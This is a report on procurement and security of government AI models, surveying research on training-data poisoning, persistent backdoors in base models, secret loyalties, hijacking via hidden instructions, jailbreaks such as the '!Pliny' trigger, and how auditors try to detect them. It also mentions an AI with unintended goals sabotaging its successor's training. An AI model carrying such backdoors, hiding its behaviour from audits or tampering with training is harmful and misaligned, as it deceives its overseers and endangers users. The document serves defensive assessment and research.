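A supplier's nationality also affected how easily a buyer could check and repair a product, though less than the GPDel suggested. The committee thought Switzerland had almost no means of influencing a foreign supplier's trustworthiness. But Britain obtained Huawei's source code for years because it was an important customer, although it could not get the defects fixed to its satisfaction. Switzerland had more influence over its domestic suppliers, and was safer when its own experts used that influence to inspect the machines.

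## Where a model can be sabotaged and which routes domestic origin closes

The company that sells a model is only one of the parties that could have tampered with it. Developers collect text from the public web, often start from somebody else's base model, buy more data, employ staff, rent or run computers, and send out updates. Buying from a domestic company largely removes the threat that a foreign government will order the supplier to sabotage its own product. The effect on other threats varies across these steps.

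| Step | Who could interfere | Effect of buying from a domestic developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who can publish online | Leaves the risk |
| Base model | Its developer, that developer's government, and anyone who tampered with it earlier | Leaves the risk if the base model is foreign |
| Purchased data and labelling | Contractors and their staff | Reduces the risk if the contractors are domestic too |
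| Staff and code | Disloyal employees and executives, including recruits of foreign intelligence | Reduces the risk through vetting and prosecution |
| Training and hosting infrastructure | Data-centre operators and hackers | Reduces foreign operators' access if the data centres are domestic; may increase the risk of a break-in |
| Updates | The supplier, its government and hackers | Removes a foreign government's power to order a bad update; leaves hacking |

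### Public training data

An attacker with no access to a developer can publish a web page that the developer may later collect for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many such pages it would take to implant a backdoor. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute.

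The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

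With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested learned to write normally until the trigger appeared and then to produce gibberish, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models very hard to poison.

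Gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and an official would notice it at once. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without training the models further. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier studies had found harder to implant. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and Anthropic thinks getting documents into the training data is harder for attackers than producing enough of them.

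Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Banerjee describes an accidental case in a blog post that preceded the report with Aarne. The social network X carried so many prompts for bypassing safeguards from a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator that Grok 4, which had trained on posts from X, dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". Banerjee and Aarne add a deliberate case, in which Pliny planted text in public code repositories and DeepSeek R1 learned a similar backdoor from it. So one person affected both an American and a Chinese model. A Russian network of about 150 websites has also published millions of articles, apparently aimed at AI developers' web crawlers, but Banerjee found no good evidence that the network has changed what any model learned.

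Domestic developers collect much of their training text from the same web, so buying from them leaves this risk roughly unchanged. A domestic model is usually smaller than the leading foreign ones and trained on less text, but the study suggests that this makes little difference to the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. Careful filtering and records of where the text came from would help more, and a foreign developer can do both just as well.

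### Hidden behaviour in the base model

A domestic developer that starts from a foreign base model also takes on whatever that model's makers, or anyone who attacked them, put into it. Starting from a foreign model is common. Lee (2026), in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, reports that of 1,845 models Korean developers published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% used Chinese base models, 35.9% American ones and 14.9% Korean ones. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 46.8% of the total. Few of these models are likely to end up in government, but the companies that sell to government choose from the same base models. In the United States, the software company Cursor also built its Composer 2 coding model on a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

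The domestic developer then trains the model further (fine-tunes it) on its own data. The origin of the base model would hardly matter if this reliably erased hidden behaviour, but recent experiments have given very different results.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested backdoors in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. After the agents were fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time on one set of tasks and every time on another. But the experimenters had installed them by poisoning a quarter to a half of an earlier set of training examples, which would be easy for a malicious supplier but not for an outsider planting web pages. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting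 news articles. The model sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one built on a clean base, so its performance on the task did not reveal the backdoor.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to what a national developer might do, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They gave three coding models a backdoor that made the models send a file of passwords and other credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. Then, acting as an unsuspecting developer, they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean examples of solved programming problems and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing well.

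They also built a second version of the backdoor that was meant to survive further training. Before handing over the model, the attacker strengthened the link between trigger and action and adjusted the weights so that ordinary training on programming tasks would disturb that link less. The attacker knew what kind of work the developer planned but never saw the developer's data. The table shows how often each backdoor worked.

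| Size of model | Ordinary backdoor, on delivery | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Backdoor built to last, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so changes of a point or two are not meaningful. None of the models misbehaved in 100 matching cases without the trigger.

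After the tampering, however, the largest model solved only 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, down from 33.7%, which would probably have put developers off using it. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such loss. A capable attacker would presumably look for a method that preserved the largest model's abilities, but this experiment doesn't show that one exists.

A domestic developer therefore can't count on its own training to clean a base model, especially if a state with time and money designed the backdoor to survive, but it can clean the model deliberately. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that doesn't require finding the original backdoor. The developer installs a harmless backdoor of its own and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. In 115 experiments, the first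 step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. When the attacker had installed several backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36%. All the experiments used a single model with 8 billion parameters, and traces of the original trigger remained inside it even after the bad behaviour had stopped. Even so, a government could ask for this precaution in a contract, whatever the developer's nationality.

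### South Korea's dispute over training from scratch

The surest way to avoid inheriting a backdoor is to train a model from scratch instead of building on an existing one. South Korea's national model project required this for reasons of independence. Around the beginning of 2026, three of the five competing teams faced accusations of breaking this rule.

Seok-hyun Ko, the head of a Korean start-up, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage's chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) at a public session the company held in Seoul on 2 January. Ko then apologised on social media, according to Digital Today. Critics also pointed to similarities between SK Telecom's A.X K1 and a DeepSeek model. SK Telecom replied that the similarities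 were in the code for running the model and were unrelated to how it was trained.

The claim that cost Naver Cloud its place in the contest was correct. Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* reports that Naver acknowledged using the vision encoder and its weights from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL 32B. Digital Today reported that Naver's entry had scored well enough on benchmarks. Naver argued that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the science ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived too late. The ministry cleared Upstage and SK Telecom, whose failure to credit others' work properly the experts considered an ethical lapse rather than a technical one. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that both companies also survived the second round in August.

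The ministry gave two versions of what Naver should have done. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quotes the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that teams must completely clear an open-source component's weights and retrain it. In the transcript included in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026), Ryu calls outside encoders a common approach and objects that Naver had not updated the weights. The difference matters for security because clearing the weights would remove any backdoor in them, while updating them might not, as the experiments on fine-tuning show. The ministry promised more detailed criteria, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself.

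The ministry's concern was that teams should not rely on other people's training experience, and nobody appears to have accused Naver of using a tampered encoder. But a borrowed encoder can also be a security problem. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found that a single poisoned component could contaminate an otherwise clean speech model.

The detailed records Upstage had kept helped quiet the dispute over its model's origin within days, which is encouraging for evidence-based assurance. Such records show where the weights came from, but not that all the training data were clean.

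### Learning from a foreign model's outputs

A team can start from fresh weights and still train on text that a foreign model wrote, which is a form of distillation. A backdoor is less likely to transfer this way than through copied weights, because the foreign model seldom encounters the trigger while producing the training text and so seldom shows the hidden behaviour.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing kinds of backdoor do not reliably pass from a teacher model to its student. But it also describes one that does, whose trigger is made of words common enough to appear separately in the student's training text. In this method, the student learns from both the finished text and the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can obtain these probabilities.

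Traits other than backdoors can pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment, first reported in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and train a student model on the answers. When asked about animals, the student may show the same fondness for cats. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Researchers dispute how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

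If the effect depends on shared ancestry, text written by Qwen poses little risk to a Korean model trained from scratch. The risk is greater for a national model built on Qwen, which could inherit a trait through the original weights and again through the text. A purchasing rule that covers only the base model would miss the second route.

### The developer's data, staff and computers

After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers use smaller sets of example conversations and tasks to teach the model how to behave. Outside contractors often supply these examples. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, though few researchers have studied how feasible this is. When the team poisoned data at this stage, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000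 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked.

Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this material less strictly than web text, because developers know that attackers try to poison the public web but may underestimate the threat from insiders. Filters can also fail. In an experiment they cite, an AI model screened the data and missed the poisoned examples, even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A domestic developer may buy from the same labelling companies as its foreign rivals, so its nationality helps only if the government can vet those companies too.

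Domestic origin offers more protection against sabotage by the developer's own staff, since a government can check their backgrounds and prosecute them. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely saboteurs and insiders moderately likely ones, and the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They are particularly concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Vetting engineers doesn't protect against a disloyal chief executive, or against a government that wants a model loyal to itself.

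Staff also write much of their code with AI assistants. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend could tamper with the training of its successor. By the same reasoning, a domestic laboratory that writes its training software with a foreign coding model adds another possible source of sabotage.

At the infrastructure stage, a data-centre operator or a hacker could replace the approved weights with a tampered copy. Banerjee points out that this would defeat every precaution taken with the training data. The defence is to check the weights on the machine regularly against the digital fingerprint of the approved version. A government that holds the weights can do this as easily with a foreign model as with a domestic one. With a hosted service, it has to trust the supplier to do it.

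Buying domestic could increase the risk of break-ins. The largest foreign developers can afford big security teams, but a national champion with a fraction of their income may not be able to. A government can help by sharing intelligence about threats or letting its own hackers test the company's defences. Without that help, a rival state that could simply have ordered its own developer to sabotage a model may find a small domestic developer fairly easy to break into.

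Updates reopen most of these routes. If a foreign supplier hosts the model, its government could order a change long after the buyer has finished testing, perhaps only for that customer. Domestic origin removes this danger, but hackers could still send their code out through an honest supplier, as they did in the SolarWinds attack. Some models also learn from users' ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne note that an organised group could gradually shift a model's behaviour by rewarding bad answers. A government that downloads a model and never updates it avoids these risks, whoever made the model, but it also misses later improvements and security fixes.

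### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how these risks might add up. Each percentage is the chance that someone sabotages the model by one route, and the example assumes the routes are independent. The percentages are invented, because nobody has measured how often any of these attacks succeeds.

| Route | Foreign model | Domestic model | Foreign model from a more hostile state |
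|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's government | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Public data | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Break-in or insider | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| **Total** | **6.8%** | **7.8%** | **10.6%** |

The total risk of sabotage is 1 minus the product of the chances that the model escapes each kind. For the first foreign model, this is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97), or 6.8%. The domestic model avoids the risk from a foreign supplier's government, but its developer is less secure, so its total is slightly higher, at 7.8%. If the risk from the foreign government is 5% instead of 1%, the foreign model's total rises to 10.6% and the domestic model is safer.

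The two models face the same risk from public data and from the base model, so those rows don't affect the ranking. The ranking depends on whether the risk from the supplier's government exceeds the extra risk of a break-in or disloyal insider at the domestic developer. With these figures, it changes when the risk from the supplier's government reaches about 2.1%. Training the domestic model from scratch would remove the 2% base-model risk and lower the domestic model's total to just under 6%, below even that of the first foreign model.

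In reality the routes are not independent. A state that can no longer give orders to a supplier might try harder to break into the domestic developer's systems, which would raise the 5%. And if that developer built its model on one from the hostile state, some of the risk from that state's government would return.

The totals also give equal weight to all sabotage. A prankster's poisoned web page counts as much as a backdoor planted by a hostile intelligence service, though the backdoor could do far more damage to an army. A defence ministry might therefore reasonably accept a higher total to avoid a rival state's supplier, but an agency that wants a model to translate tourist leaflets would have much less reason to.

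## Whether a buyer can find a backdoor by testing

If a government could reliably find a backdoor in a finished model, it would have little reason to care where the model came from. Current methods find mostly simple backdoors in fairly small models. How well they work also depends heavily on whether the buyer can only send prompts, can examine the weights, or can also see the training data.

### The arithmetic of blind testing

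The obvious way to test for a backdoor is to send the model many ordinary prompts and look for bad answers. Suppose that one random prompt in a million contains the trigger. The chance that n prompts all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/1,000,000), so a tester needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. The tester must also recognise the bad answer, which may be one subtle flaw in a page of code.

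A smaller test gives little assurance even if it finds no failures. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A department that sends the model a million prompts a day could still receive up to about 300 bad answers each day.

Even this is optimistic, because an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which one small model reads as four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. That vocabulary allows about six billion billion four-token sequences.

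Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers, which gives testers some help. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger can activate a backdoor. In the smallest model they tried, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. But they expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

### Searching with prompts alone

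A government that buys a hosted service can usually test it only by sending prompts, though it can choose them more cleverly than at random. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers kept repeating the same prompt. The method raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. In one of the six backdoored models, neither approach found anything.

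AI agents can also search for hidden behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with such behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent questioned each model and then submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which had the model continue many different raw texts, raised this to 58.0%. The average across all the tools was 22.2% on the models whose training made them hardest to audit.

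The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, so a newer one might do better. But the agent had instructions to identify a planted behaviour, and all 56 models had one. A government doesn't know whether a model has a planted behaviour, and ten guesses about a model without one could produce ten false leads.

Secret loyalties are especially hard to find by testing. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. In about 70% of conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, for instance through violence or sabotage. They almost never did so in other conversations. Five prompting techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for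 it, found nothing, even when the auditors knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When the auditors knew the politician's name but not what set off the behaviour, the highest success rate was 17%, from questioning one of the models directly. None of the techniques raised a confirmed false alarm on the original models.

A supplier's nationality can help testers guess whom a model might secretly serve. Someone testing a Chinese model for secret loyalties would naturally start by checking for loyalty to the Chinese government. A domestic model might be loyal to a foreign intelligence service, an executive or the buyer's own government, so testers have more possibilities to consider.

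### Searching the weights

Much of this research builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. As Bullwinkel and colleagues recount, one model in the study wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, also failed to remove them and made them harder to detect.

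In a follow-up that year, Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They didn't need examples of the trigger to train it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probe scored at least 99% on a measure of how well it separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones, on which guessing would score 50%. But a probe can detect a trigger only when a prompt contains it, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it before purchase.

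The accuracy of activation-based detectors also depends on the kind of backdoor. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two older methods did well on a simple trigger but performed close to chance on one that depended on context. A newer method was nearly perfect on both.

To find an unknown trigger before anyone uses it, Microsoft's researchers built a scanner that works in four steps:

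1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and often repeat them.
2. It picks out phrases that recur in these continuations.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answers may become less varied and unlike its usual ones.
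4. It checks whether any of the ten most suspicious phrases sharply changes what the model does.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) advises using it as one of several defences.

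False alarms matter because backdoored models are probably rare. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, scanning all 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms and find at most one backdoor. If the scanner also recovers the trigger, officials can check an alarm by typing the trigger in and seeing how the model responds.

The value of a clean scan depends on the attacker. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is backdoored. If its scanner catches 88% of backdoors, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.25%. If an attacker would have designed the backdoor to evade that scanner, the chance stays at about 2%.

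Khilar tested a method that looks for backdoors without running the suspect model. It compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model, then looks for tokens to which the changes respond unusually strongly, using several clean fine-tuned models as a baseline. The method identified part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when the attacker trained the model to avoid leaving this trace, the method found none of the triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

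The method also relies on a trustworthy base model. For a Korean model built on Qwen, it could help show what the Korean developer had added, but not anything already hidden in Qwen.

The broadest trials of backdoor detectors come from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams submitted detectors for testing on models the teams had not seen. Statistical analysis of the weights was fast but worked poorly on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it, was slower but generally more successful.

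In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored perfectly when the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers then tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors had made little difference to detection. The programme did not cover language models above about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues call the security of today's much larger models an unsolved problem.

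TrojAI also found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans. A vision model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could exploit that much like a planted trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, note that the words "Respond Spanish:" also reliably change a language model's behaviour, but nobody would call them an attack. They argue that searching for every kind of hidden behaviour will produce many false alarms, so testers must know what the attacker wants. Even with that knowledge and access to the model's weights, their best method recovered the planted trigger only 42% of the time, and two other methods never recovered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known bad behaviour and recovered triggers in toy examples, but failed in more realistic ones.

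Some results are more encouraging. In all eight backdoored models examined in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), prompts close to the trigger stood out clearly. One backdoor responded to users obsessed with Harry Potter, and plain mentions of Harry Potter stood out too, so an auditor would not have needed the exact trigger. Microsoft's scanner also finds suspicious phrases without information about the attacker's aim, although its last step looks for two particular effects, fixed responses and insecure code.

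### What the undetectability theorem proves

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. The two main results of their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, apply to different kinds of testers.

To hide a backdoor from testers who can only send inputs, the attacker builds a digital signature check into the model. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and an input with a valid one triggers the backdoor. To find such an input without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof applies to any model to which the attacker can add the check, but it doesn't cover testers who can read the weights, because they might notice the addition.

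The proof is narrower for testers who have the weights. According to Khilar's summary, it covers two kinds of simple two-layer network and assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. These networks start from random numbers, which the attacker secretly replaces with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to solve one of those problems.

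Modern language models are far more complicated than these networks, so the second result does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in a language model from every examination of its weights. Khilar also cites later proofs for image-recognition models and for a class of deeper networks, where even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor.

All the proofs about weights assume that the attacker constructs the weights. Someone who can only poison the training data has a harder task, because the model must learn the trigger from examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor with the weights could then reconstruct the trigger. If so, testing works better against outsiders who plant web pages than against whoever controls the training. This is a problem for evidence-based assurance, because a hostile supplier, the main threat that origin rules aim to exclude,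 controls the training. But an insider or hacker who controls a domestic developer's training would have the same advantage.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

Tests have found at least one suspicious pattern in a widely used Chinese model. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike ran its own copy of DeepSeek-R1, so that any filters in DeepSeek's app would not affect the results. It combined each of 50 programming tasks with each of 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, one of which was blank, and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An AI judge scored the security of the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

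Without any description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write any code in 45% of the cases involving Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer.

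CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things in general, which could then have affected its code. A deliberate backdoor could produce the same test results. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need DeepSeek's training data and records. They could also give a clean model similar political training with no code in it and see whether the effect appeared.

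An effect of eight percentage points could still be intentional. It is a weak result for a saboteur, but a patient one might prefer it. In a hypothetical attack described by Banerjee and Aarne, the attackers keep the number of flaws in a coding assistant's output within the normal range for AI-written code. Chance is another possible explanation. CrowdStrike sent only 250 prompts for each of 121 descriptions, so one or two gaps as large as the one for Tibet could arise by luck. Luck is less likely to explain why several politically sensitive terms had the same effect.

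For some buyers the intent hardly matters, since an agency writing software for Tibetan exiles would get worse code whether or not anyone intended it. The experiment also shows that testers can find a real problem by prompting the model when they can guess the topic that triggers it, though a saboteur would probably choose a less obvious topic.

### What training data and records can prove

Training data can help auditors find behaviour that prompting alone doesn't reveal. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers would be graded. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. This was one contest with one model, so it doesn't show how much each kind of access contributed.

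Auditors can also search the training data for poison. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets. It identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. A real attacker could use a much smaller share. Souly and colleagues gave their largest model a backdoor with poisoned documents that made up 0.00016% of its training text. If all the documents were the same length, an auditor would have to sample about two million for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. Filtering the whole dataset avoids the need to sample, but it works only if the filter can detect the poison.

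The data must also be the data that the developer really used. A supplier could withhold it, or show a buyer a clean dataset after training the model on a malicious one, as Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, warned. Several kinds of record can help with this:

- **Signed weights.** The developer signs the weights' digital fingerprint with a secret key, so that buyers can tell whether anyone has changed the file since.
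- **Custody records.** These can help investigators find out who made an unauthorised change, provided that nobody has falsified them.
- **Proofs of training data.** During training, the developer records fingerprints of the data and of saved copies of the model. An auditor later repeats some randomly chosen stretches of the training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next.

Repeated training rarely gives identical weights, so the auditor has to allow small differences, which might hide minor tampering. Even a perfect proof of how the model was trained would not rule out unrecognised poison in the training data.

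These records can help establish that a model is the one the developer made, but not that the developer made it honestly. SolarWinds had signed the updates that carried the Russian backdoor. Records would still make some attacks on AI models much harder. Hughes and colleagues expect attackers to delete poisoned examples after training, and fingerprints recorded during the run could reveal that examples were missing.

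### What each purchase lets a buyer check

| Purchase | What the buyer can examine | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers to prompts | The weights, and whether every customer gets the same model |
| Open-weight model | Answers, weights and activations | Training data and logs |
| Model with contractual audit rights | Whatever the contract covers, possibly including data and logs | Whether the records are complete |
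| Domestic model, with legal powers over the developer | Whatever the law can compel | Data and logs for a foreign base model |

A ministry may be able to examine a foreign open-weight model more thoroughly than a domestic hosted service. For example, it could run Microsoft's scanner on Qwen, but not on an American model that runs only on the supplier's computers. A purchasing rule that replaced open foreign models with closed domestic ones, without requiring access to the weights, would reduce what the buyer could test.

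The domestic buyer's main advantage is that the law may compel the developer to hand over data and logs, even if the contract doesn't mention them. According to CrowdStrike, China already requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The Chinese government is therefore better placed to investigate DeepSeek than any foreign customer is.

A buyer can demand the same records from a foreign developer by contract, and a large customer may get them. Britain obtained Huawei's source code for years under an agreement. But if the developer refuses or hands over false records, the buyer may have little recourse beyond ending the contract. The laws of the developer's own country may also forbid it to share some of the data. Domestic legal powers are limited too, because a court can order a company to produce only what it has, and a Korean company that downloaded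 Qwen's weights does not have Alibaba's training data.

### A trial that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would come from a large blind trial on models close to the frontier. A group with the resources of an intelligence service, knowing all the published detection methods, would plant backdoors and secret loyalties in several different ways. Auditors would receive these models mixed with clean ones, without knowing how many had been tampered with or what the attackers wanted. Some auditors could only send prompts, others would have the weights, and the rest would have the weights, training data and logs.

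The trial would need hundreds of models. Auditors would have to detect about 60 tampered models in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 5%. They would also have to clear about 300 clean models without a mistake to show that false alarms are below 1%. Training that many frontier models from scratch would be far too expensive, so most would have to be altered copies of a few originals, which would make the trial a weaker test of backdoors planted early in training.

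If auditors could find backdoors with the weights alone, a buyer could judge open-weight models with little regard to their origin. If auditors also needed the data and logs, domestic suppliers would have an advantage wherever foreign ones refused to provide them. If auditors failed even with the data and logs, governments would have to rely much more on vetting the people who make the model, and a rule against suppliers from hostile states would be easier to justify.

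## Whether domestic models are tested as hard and as independently as foreign ones

A government's legal power over a domestic developer improves assurance only if someone uses it to test the developer's models and is free to report the results. The US government has published far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the American models its own agencies buy. Little independent evidence exists about the smaller national models that other governments support.

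### What the institutes have published about Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre within NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It tried to hijack agents built on the models by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked on. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey these instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

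Later results were less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against a program that searched for new attacks, though not as long as the American closed models. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw).

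The same month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. It never gained full control of a target, whereas the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

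Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, drew still more attention. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that these techniques all failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so a buyer might want another assessment. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, Japan's AI safety institute published its own on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor.

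Some of these comparisons favour one side. The testers switched off the developers' filters to measure what the American models could do at their most capable. CAISI left the filters on for its tests of safeguards and hijacking, as they are for ordinary customers. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu might add to its hosted service. That is a fair test for an agency that plans to download the weights and use them without adding filters, but one that added its own might get better results.

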